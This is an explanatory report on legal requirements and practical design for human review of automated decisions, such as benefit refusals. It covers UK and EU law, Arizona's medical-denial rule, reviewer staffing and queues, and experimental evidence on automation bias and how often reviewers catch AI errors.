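The ICO requires a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the individual. Suppose the illustrative agency reviews 500 of its 10,000 monthly decisions a week after the letters go out. All 10,000 are still solely automated, including the 500 it reviewed. If the agency instead holds the 1,000 least confident cases for a reviewer, only those 1,000 can count as human decisions. The agency also cannot limit the safeguards to refusals, because the ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as having a legal effect.

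When a system only applies a simple rule that a human has set, the ICO regards the human, not the software, as the decision-maker. Its example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Canada's directive makes a similar distinction. Under either approach, an agency could label a judgement, such as whether holiday pay is regular income, as a mere calculation.

Mislabelling seems to be common. *Inside Privacy* also summarises a report for which the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. Many described the tools as supporting human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used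 automated decision-making in 2024. That figure may be too low if many of the others misclassified their systems.

The five criteria describe the conditions of a review but not its results. A trained official with full authority and every payslip on her screen could meet them all and still miss most of the errors. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for somewhat more. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This recommendation is not law, and it would be hard to satisfy if the reviewer sees the system's answer first.

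### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, while the GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data. The AI Act's strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A benefits agency in the EU will probably have to comply with both laws.

Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The European Commission's *Article 14* allows the provider to build these measures into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both. Article 14(3) does not require a person to review every case. An agency could plausibly comply by having staff approve doubtful cases, check a random sample of the rest and carry out periodic reviews, if that combination suits the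 risks.

Article 14(5) sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which can exempt some of the uses where a false match does most harm.

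The word "separately" matters. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they would catch 84%. The gain shrinks if the second person sees that the first has already agreed, or if both look at the same poor image. Uber's two-person team shows that having a second reviewer doesn't prove a real review took place either.

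The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits and biometric identification, apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which were open for consultation until 23 June. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, quotes the Commission as writing that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change.

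The Act exempts some systems that play a minor role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. In its recruitment examples, software that extracts information from CVs can qualify, but software that ranks applicants cannot. By analogy, a tool that only copies figures from payslips for an official might be exempt, but the illustrative agency's system, which refuses claims, would not be. A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it otherwise fits an exemption.

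Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR does not ensure compliance with the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and the user have met the Act's oversight duties and made the overseers aware of automation bias. Those duties concern how the two organisations design the oversight, while the test under Article 22 is whether a person was really involved in the decision.

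### Arizona requires a doctor for denials

Some laws specify who must review a decision. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, applies when a health plan denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation because the treatment is not medically necessary. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a medical director must review the case individually before the denial, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject, so a health plan should take the exact duties from the statute.

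Software may still gather the data, apply rules and recommend a denial. But the law does not allow the practice Knight describes at large insurers, where reviewers study the complex cases, glance at the others and approve the whole batch. Each denial then has a name and a timestamp, even though nobody judged it individually.

The requirement covers only denials, where a mistake can leave a patient without treatment. It takes less reviewer time than a rule that covers every decision. If the illustrative agency refused 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants, reviewing every refusal would take 500 hours a month instead of 1,667. Because the requirement doesn't cover approvals, the organisation needs to review a sample of them to find wrongful ones.

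Knight also recommends keeping the data, rules and recommendation as they stood when the reviewer decided. These can change later, and an insurer that has only the current versions cannot show what its medical director considered. The same records would help an organisation in Uber's position.

### Choosing between a sample and a person for every case

An organisation can work through the rules in this order, for each type of decision:

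1. **Look for a law that names the reviewer.** A medical-necessity denial in Arizona needs a medical director, and a remote biometric match in the EU needs two people unless the exception applies. Where such a law exists, a sample can only be an addition.
2. **Check whether the software makes a significant decision about a person.** Asking for a missing document usually isn't one, so sampled review is normally lawful on its own. Granting, refusing or suspending a benefit is significant, and so may be selecting someone for a fraud investigation.
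3. **For significant decisions under the EU GDPR, look for an exception.** If a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent covers the decision, the organisation can combine sampled review with the required safeguards. Special category data narrows these exceptions. If none applies, a person must review each case before the decision takes effect.
4. **For significant decisions under the UK GDPR, check for special category data.** If there is none, the organisation can use sampled review with the four safeguards. If there is some, it also needs one of the permitted grounds, and without one a person must review each case first.
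5. **Check whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.** If so, the organisation must also provide proportionate oversight from 2 December 2027, whatever the earlier steps allow.

The safeguards also need staff. If 300 of the illustrative agency's applicants ask for a human each month and each request takes half an hour, the requests add 150 hours of work to the 83 hours for the sample. The total is still far less than reviewing all 10,000 cases would take.

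For the warehouse worker, the result depends on where she lives. A British agency could let the system refuse her claim, as long as it told her about the automated decision and had a person reconsider it if she objected. An agency in an EU country could do the same only under a law that authorises it. Without such a law, an official has to check her payslips before the agency sends a refusal.

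## Setting up approval before a decision takes effect

Once the benefits agency knows which decisions need a person's approval, it has to specify who reviews them, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on who is answerable when large language models cause harm. The studies tend to call for human oversight without stating these details.

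A workable procedure has four steps, shown here for the warehouse worker's claim:

1. **Hold the decision.** The system saves its refusal as a proposal. The software that sends letters and starts or stops payments cannot act on it yet.
2. **Show the reviewer the evidence.** She sees the three payslips, the tax record and the eligibility rule as well as the system's conclusion.
3. **Record her judgement and her reasons.**
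4. **Release, change or escalate.** She approves the refusal, replaces it with a grant or, if she cannot settle the case, passes it to a named colleague with more expertise.

The hold should be part of the software. If it exists only in a staff manual, staff facing a backlog can skip it, or a careless update can bypass it, without anyone noticing. The agency can test the hold by trying to send a letter for a case that nobody has approved.

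A reviewer should escalate only the cases she cannot settle herself, and she should be able to disagree with the system without escalating. If she can confirm a refusal alone but needs a supervisor to turn it into a grant, disagreeing takes her longer than agreeing. She can often settle a doubtful case by phoning the applicant.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), describes nearly the same procedure in its guide to the AI Act's rules on human oversight. In one of the guide's invented examples, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family. A public official checks the proposal against the family's economic and social information and sets the final amount, and the system records both figures. AESIA usually recommends this arrangement for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases. It is less supportive of review after the fact, because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse.

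That advice goes further than the Act, and the guide is not binding. AESIA last revised the guide in December 2025 and planned to update it again once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus, so an agency should check for a newer version.

### What the reviewer sees

Each figure on the screen should link to the document it came from. Clicking on the warehouse worker's monthly income should take the reviewer to the payslip line that reads "holiday pay". The screen should also show what the system could not read or did not use.

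AESIA wants officials to get this information in plain language, including how consistently the system treats similar families. That comparison helps a reviewer notice when a family's result differs from the others. But it would mislead her about holiday pay, because the system makes the same mistake every time, so the refusal would look consistent.

Explanations can mislead in a similar way. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. "Income above the limit" is that sort of explanation, and in the warehouse worker's case it is false. A link to the payslip is more useful because the reviewer can check it.

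The EDPS also recommends showing the system's confidence scores. Because such scores can be very unreliable, the agency should test them first and leave them off the screen if they do not help predict errors. The checklist's other advice is easier to accept, such as hiding sensitive data the reviewer does not need, making the override button easy to reach and testing the screen with the people who will use it. Pre-selecting "approve" would undo much of the benefit of these measures.

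### What the record contains

An organisation that cannot show what its reviewers did may lose in court, as Uber did. The ICO expects a log of the reviewers' decisions and of what they considered in reaching them. For the warehouse worker, the record could look like this (details illustrative):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System's proposal | Refuse: monthly income above the limit |
| System version | The version and rules in use that day |
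| Evidence the reviewer opened | All three payslips, tax record |
| Reviewer's finding before she saw the proposal | Regular income below the limit |
| Final decision | Grant |
| Reason | Second payslip includes a one-off payment for unused holiday |
| Time | Opened 10:02, decided 10:11 |
| Follow-up | Reported as a possible fault in how the system reads payslips |

The software can fill in most of these entries. The reviewer has to write only her finding, the reason and any follow-up, which should take about a minute.

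### Whether the system's answer comes first or last

If the reviewer sees "refuse" before she opens the file, she will probably look for grounds to refuse. The agency can avoid this by asking for her finding before showing her the proposal. According to the EDPS, some radiology departments encourage clinicians to work in this order, which can reduce automation bias. The next section covers the experiments.

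If reviewers see the system's answer only after reaching their own, the agency can also learn what they would have decided alone and how often they drop a correct finding once they see that the system disagrees.

The drawback is that reaching a decision takes longer than checking one. If it takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the illustrative agency needs 333 hours instead of 167 for its 1,000 doubtful cases. Deciding all 10,000 cases this way would require twice as many reviewers as checking them would.

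In a less demanding version, the reviewer gives one key fact before she sees the proposal, such as the applicant's regular monthly income in a housing support case. She has to read the payslips to find it, but she does not have to work through the eligibility rules twice. This seems a sensible default for refusals. When a decision cannot wait, showing her the proposal immediately may be the only practical choice.

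### Accepting should take as much effort as rejecting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes documents about the tool that the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The documents show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

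The ICO quotes the Home Office's reply that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones and that they have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even if all of this is true, a tired official may still find it easier to accept. Privacy International does not report how often officials accept recommendations, so the documents show an incentive to accept but not how strongly it affects decisions.

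An agency could create the same imbalance by accident. The ICO asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and a developer who reads only that request will build a text box that appears when the reviewer disagrees. The ICO also asks organisations to log what reviewers considered in their final decisions, which includes cases where they agreed.

A compulsory text box for every decision is fairer, but reviewers may soon paste in "evidence checked, decision correct". A specific question, such as "Which payments did you count as regular income?", works better because it takes the same effort whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the AI, and she can't answer it properly without opening the payslips.

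### One reviewer or two

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently. Reviewers can work in sequence, with the second checking the first one's decision, or in parallel, without knowing each other's decisions. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable where there is time for deliberation, and notes that parallel review prevents one reviewer's judgement from influencing another's.

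Parallel review is therefore better for catching errors. Sequential review is easier to organise and makes clear who is accountable, but the second reviewer can easily end up merely countersigning the first reviewer's decision.

Two reviewers also change more correct decisions by mistake than one does. If each objects to 1% of correct decisions and either objection changes the result, almost 2% of correct decisions are changed. A disagreement should therefore lead to a third review. The EDPS asks for a documented tie-breaker, with escalation to senior management if necessary, and for a record of how often reviewers disagree.

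A second review doubles the work, so few agencies can review every decision twice. If the example agency proposes to suspend 100 payments a month, reviewing those cases a second time adds about 17 hours of work a month.

### When time runs out

Every approval procedure needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. Releasing the system's decision after, say, five days is the most convenient rule, but it lets the most decisions through unreviewed in the busiest weeks. It also defeats the legal purpose of the review, because a refusal issued automatically has had no human involvement.

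Holding the case indefinitely can also harm the warehouse worker, who can miss her rent while she waits for a reviewer, just as she can after a wrong refusal.

While a case awaits review, the default should be whatever causes the affected person the least lasting harm. For a proposed suspension, that means continuing to pay until somebody has reviewed the case. For a new claim, the agency could move the case to the front of the queue, alert a supervisor and make a provisional payment if the claimant's rent is due. Some provisional payments will go to people who turn out not to qualify, so the agency should decide in advance whether to reclaim that money.

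The ICO suggests having a manual or partly manual process to fall back on if reviewers find a serious problem with the system, and agreeing how long the fallback should last. The same process can handle cases whose review is overdue. The log should list these cases separately so that nobody counts them as approvals.

### How many reviewers it takes

Reviewing all 10,000 cases takes 1,667 hours a month. Twelve full-time reviewers could manage that only if each spent nearly 140 hours a month on cases. After leave, training, meetings and breaks, 120 hours is more realistic, so the agency needs 14 reviewers.

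Some of the lost hours protect the quality of the reviews. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. If a manager cancels these breaks to recover the hours, reviewers may complete more reviews but catch fewer errors.

If the agency hires only three reviewers, they have 360 hours between them, or about 2.2 minutes per case, which is barely enough time to open three payslips.

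In the same 360 hours, the reviewers could review 2,160 cases carefully. Reviewing the 1,000 least confident cases and a random 1,160 of the rest would catch about 78 errors if the confidence scores work as assumed earlier. To do as well by rushing through all 10,000, the reviewers would have to catch 39% of the errors with about a fifth of the time per case. That seems unlikely, and they would also have 10,000 chances to make a mistaken change instead of 2,160.

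### Why a nearly full queue grows

Fourteen reviewers have 1,680 hours a month for 1,667 hours of work. This keeps them busy 99% of the time and leaves only 13 hours to spare, enough for 80 cases.

The table shows how long different teams need to clear a backlog of 500 cases. That is about one working day's intake, so a day-long computer failure could cause it.

| Reviewers (illustrative agency) | Share of capacity in use | Spare capacity per month | Time to clear 500 extra cases |
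|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 107% | None; the queue grows by 640 cases | Never |
| 14 | 99% | 80 cases | About 6 months |
| 15 | 93% | 800 cases | Under 3 weeks |
| 16 | 87% | 1,520 cases | About 10 days |

The fifteenth reviewer costs $5,760 a month at the illustrative rate and gives the team ten times as much spare capacity.

Even without a computer failure, a team that is 99% busy builds up a backlog. A formula in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way to limit the load on people who review AI output, shows why:

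next backlog = max(0, backlog + new work − capacity)

Reviewers cannot review cases that have not arrived, so they cannot save the unused hours of a quiet month for a busy one. Suppose 9,000 cases arrive in May and 11,000 in June, so that the average is still 10,000 a month. The 14 reviewers have 180 hours left over in May and fall 920 cases behind in June. If every later month brings 10,000 cases, they need almost a year to catch up.

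Under Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the average wait in months equals the backlog divided by the number of cases the team finishes per month. With 920 cases waiting and about 10,000 finished each month, applicants wait roughly two extra working days.

A two-day delay may be tolerable. The greater danger is that reviewers see the queue and speed up. Cutting a minute from each review gives them about 11% more capacity, and the delay soon disappears. A manager who tracks only the waiting time will conclude that the problem is solved.

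*Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of teams that check AI output. In the model, when reviewers' attention is scarce, it is rational to let more low- and medium-risk outputs through unchecked and to spend less effort on the risky ones that remain. An agency can openly let more outputs through by changing its routing rules, but it should resist reducing effort on the risky ones, because reviewers would then catch a smaller share of errors in the cases where errors are most likely.

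In the model, AI can also reduce the average time people spend on a task while making the average wait longer, so the agency should measure both. The AI route saves staff time in the model only if review and rework from missed errors take less time than a person needs to handle the case from scratch. In the illustrative agency, reviewers who check every case miss 80 errors a month. If each error takes five hours to sort out later, rework adds an average of 2.4 minutes per case to the 10-minute review, and the agency should compare the total of 12.4 minutes with manual handling.

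### What to do when the queue is full

Adding reviewers works, but not this month, because they need training first. The agency should hire before the team reaches full capacity.

Slowing the system down helps if the system itself generates the cases. Software that selects existing claimants for an income check, for example, can select fewer of them. But new applications arrive regardless of the software's speed, so slowing it down only makes applicants wait at an earlier stage.

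The quickest remedy is to review fewer cases. If the example agency reviews only its 1,000 doubtful cases, two reviewers can do the work in about 70% of their time. The agency can do this only where the law allows software to decide the other 9,000, and it should keep reviewing a sample of those. If the law requires a person to decide every case, the agency has to either hire more reviewers or accept longer waits.

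Managers should agree on the order of these measures beforehand. Otherwise the reviewers will probably absorb the overload by working faster.

### A limit on each reviewer's load

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues make this a formal control in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report they wrote at Australia's Gradient Institute for the federal industry department. The report covers AI agents, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, but its advice on reviewers applies equally to benefit decisions.

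The organisation sets the maximum load that each reviewer can sustain in each period, at each level of risk. If the load exceeds this limit, the system must introduce a delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The organisation also tracks how long cases have been in the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, and the rates of escalation and override. To test reviewers, it places cases known to be wrong, called seeded errors, in the queue and tracks the share that reviewers detect.

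The figures are most useful together. If cases wait longer while review times stay steady, the team is too small. If the queue is short but review times are falling and reviewers are catching fewer errors, they are rushing, which is worse and harder to notice.

*Flow-by-Flow* offers a method for finding the limit but does not suggest a number. For each type of task, the organisation plots daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then sets the limit safely below the point where errors start to rise. In the illustrative agency, a reviewer with six reviewing hours a day can handle 36 cases. If errors start to rise at 32, the agency might set the limit at 30 and would then need 17 reviewers instead of 14. US rules similarly limit how many cervical smears one person may read in a day.

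The plot can mislead because a wrongful refusal enters the records only if somebody discovers it, often months later and after an appeal, and because busy days may bring harder cases. The agency therefore needs to check the limit with seeded errors, as *Flow-by-Flow* recommends.

AESIA accepts deliberate errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real ones. It recommends using them before launch and in training. An example is an aid proposal that does not fit the family's income. The EDPS allows them in regular use if they do not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work. Using an invented applicant, with software that blocks any letter or payment in her name, would largely address AESIA's concern. Tests in the live queue are also more realistic, because reviewers in a training room know they are being watched.

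### Signs that approval has become a formality

Most of the signs are in the log:

- Reviewers approve cases faster than anyone could read the evidence. The average can hide this, because a few long reviews offset many that last ten seconds.
- Dozens of approvals carry almost the same time, which suggests that someone approved them as a batch.
- Reviewers confirm refusals without opening the payslips.
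- The software demands reasons only for disagreement, or the reasons for agreeing are all identical.
- One reviewer never changes anything, while colleagues with similar cases regularly do.

None of these is proof, because an experienced reviewer may need only a minute for a simple case, and a file can stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it. Agreement rates prove little either. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To find out whether that much agreement was justified, someone has to re-examine a sample of the cases without seeing the recommendations.

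Other signs appear only when someone talks to the reviewers. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who read only the log would see that advisers nearly always agreed with the algorithm, but not why.

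Performance targets can have the same effect. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A benefits agency that praises its reviewers for clearing the queue also gives them a reason to approve decisions without checking the payslips.

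## How often reviewers catch the system's mistakes

The illustrative agency's reviewers are assumed to catch 60% of the errors in the files they read, which is probably a generous figure. When researchers gave doctors and radiologists wrong advice from an AI system, most groups caught fewer than 60% of the errors. In some experiments people also replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

### Doctors working with a failing system

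Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system starts to fail. In the study, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Each sound came with an AI recommendation, and the researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

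In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

In the first block, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly. They would have scored 90% by copying every recommendation, so they must have rejected some correct ones. They rejected about 10% of the correct recommendations if nobody caught the one wrong recommendation, and about 21% if everyone caught it.

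In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they scored 58%, which means they caught 58% of the errors. That is close to the agency's 60%, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have caught about half the errors.

Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation, which measured their unaided accuracy. This did not fall significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI system but worse than this unaided baseline, so the advice made their answers worse.

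After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made people doubt themselves first. A benefits official who keeps disagreeing with the system may likewise conclude that she has misunderstood the rules.

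This was one laboratory session on one narrow task, and real systems seldom fail so quickly or completely. The use of students as participants doesn't seem to explain the result, because experience made no difference.

### Wrong suggestions in breast screening

Catch rates were lower in an older, better-known experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating from a supposed AI system for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

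When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. The system was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. The figures also don't show how well the same radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

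Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with a commercial product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of them without the software and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated on these images slightly less often when they had the software.

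The software had also marked something suspicious in 14 cases without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, up from 21% without it, which suggests they weren't simply following its marks. The researchers think readers may dismiss false marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A false mark at least gives readers a specific spot to check, which they don't get when the software misses a cancer.

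The study allows only a rough estimate because it had just ten readers and the unaided round always came first. A Milan experiment supports the study's finding. Radiologists in that experiment followed deliberately incorrect AI advice in about a third of cases, according to Tschabuschnig in *Women's Imaging Insider*.

If missing marks are the harder problem, the agency should worry most about what its system leaves out, such as a supplement an applicant qualifies for but did not request. But the evidence on omissions is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and noticed omissions about as often as false statements. Either way, a short list of things to check in every file, regardless of what the system has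 flagged, would be an easy precaution.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defective work without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

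### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Discrimination is harder to catch than a misread payslip, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied it at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one from each pair, and earned a few euros depending on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

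Some participants had no AI advice. Others used either a "generic" model, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" model, which ignored both. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these users followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair model's. Participants without AI tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic model favoured men.

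However, even when the model graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also overrode the fair model in favour of the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

Frequent overrides therefore don't prove careful review any more than frequent agreement does. To tell a good override from a prejudiced one, the agency needs to know the reviewer's reason and compare overrides between groups of applicants. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so an official who believes her managers want fewer grants may well let a doubtful refusal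 stand.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which reduces the risk of judging human review by its worst results alone. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

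On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with that better performer, people with AI did worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as a benefits reviewer does (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something, though that gain could be due to chance.

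The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Two of the paper's examples come from the same research team. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

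The system in this example is right in 98% of cases. If officials working alone would be right in 95%, this pattern suggests that having them review everything would make the decisions slightly worse. They may still be much better than the system at cases with irregular income, and if so, they should spend their time on those. The system's confidence scores show which cases it has low confidence in, but a person wouldn't necessarily do better on them. The agency could find out where officials do better by having them decide a few hundred cases of each type without seeing the system's answer.

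These experiments used systems that are now several years old. Better systems do not necessarily make human review more useful, because reviewers outperform them on fewer tasks.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

When one decision in 50 is wrong, an official who reviews 36 files a day encounters an error about every day and a half. People are bad at finding things that appear so rarely, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in half of the searches and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

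According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the low-prevalence effect also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, and training does not remove it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in classic vigilance experiments appears only briefly, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, so looking away for a moment does not fully explain the effect. A benefits file also stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

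One explanation is that people who answer "nothing here" again and again start to answer too quickly, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as a response habit. Another is that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that this is the main reason people miss rare targets. The two explanations call for different remedies, because slowing the work would help with haste but might give the mind more time to wander.

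Reading a payslip differs from looking for a shape in a picture, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the general problem probably does. It also means that most experiments on AI advice were too easy in one respect, because the AI was wrong so often. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases Dratsch and colleagues used and 47% of those Taib and colleagues used. Reviewers who meet errors in 2% of their files may catch a smaller share.

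Reviewers in a laboratory lack some reasons to be careful, because no patient or claimant suffers from their mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on mostly artificial tasks.

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases makes errors more common among the cases they see. In the agency, it raises the share of wrong decisions in the queue from 2% to 12%, so a reviewer sees about four a day. The gain would be smaller in breast screening, where Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that removing the least suspicious half of the images would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Even the agency's 12% is not high by the standards of this research. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets are present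 10% of the time or less.

### Counting the errors that reviewers add

The agency's reviewers fix 120 errors a month but add 98 by wrongly changing 1% of correct decisions, a net gain of 22. In general, if N is the number of cases, p the share that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, then

net gain = N × (p × c − (1 − p) × f).

Review removes more errors than it adds only if f, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, is below p × c / (1 − p), where p is the system's error rate and c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct. For the agency, that limit is 1.2%, so reviewers who wrongly change one correct decision in 80 (1.25%) add more errors than they remove.

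The table applies the experiments' catch rates to the agency, still assuming that reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. The experimental tasks differ too much from the agency's work for these figures to be forecasts, but the figures show how little room for error there is.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Errors fixed, of 200 | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
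| Illustrative agency | 60% | 120 | +22 |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 58% | 117 | +19 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | 46% | 91 | −7 |
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | 39% | 78 | −20 |
| Biro and colleagues, planted errors in messages | 25–33% | 50–67 | −48 to −31 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | 20% | 40 | −58 |

The 1% may be too low. Participants in the heart-sound experiment went against at least 10% of correct recommendations in the first block. At 10%, the agency's reviewers would create 980 errors a month. Payslips are less ambiguous than heart murmurs, so the agency's actual rate should be far lower, but the agency won't know unless it measures it.

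Review is even less likely to reduce errors when the system is more accurate. Suppose the supplier halves the error rate to 1%, and reviewers catch only 45% of errors because they see them less often. They would fix 45 errors a month but create 99 new ones if they still changed 1% of correct decisions. The agency would then have 154 wrong decisions a month with review and 100 without it. The difference would be smaller if reviewers also changed fewer correct decisions as they grew used to agreeing with the system, which may happen.

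Counting every error equally is too crude, however, because a wrong refusal can make someone lose her home, while a wrong grant mostly costs the agency money. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals and they contain 150 of the errors. If the agency reviews only the refusals, it fixes 90 wrong ones and wrongly grants about 29 claims, at a cost of $24,000. The limit on f rises to 3.2%, and the mistakes reviewers add are mostly the less harmful kind.

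The agency can also check the overrides. When reviewers read all 10,000 cases, they change only 218 decisions, and a second person can re-examine those in about 36 hours. If that person reverses half of the 98 mistaken changes and leaves the good ones alone, the net gain rises from 22 to 71. The second person should also recheck a similar number of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, because otherwise reviewers will learn that they can avoid a second look by agreeing.

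### Judging before seeing the system's answer

Asking reviewers for their own finding before showing them the system's is a popular remedy for automation bias, and 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues found that such techniques can reduce overreliance. In the heart-sound experiment, however, participants who judged first did no better overall than the others, and in the last block they did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. The mismatched pictures may have caused that difference, and one experiment with 24 people in each group is not enough to establish whether judging first helps.

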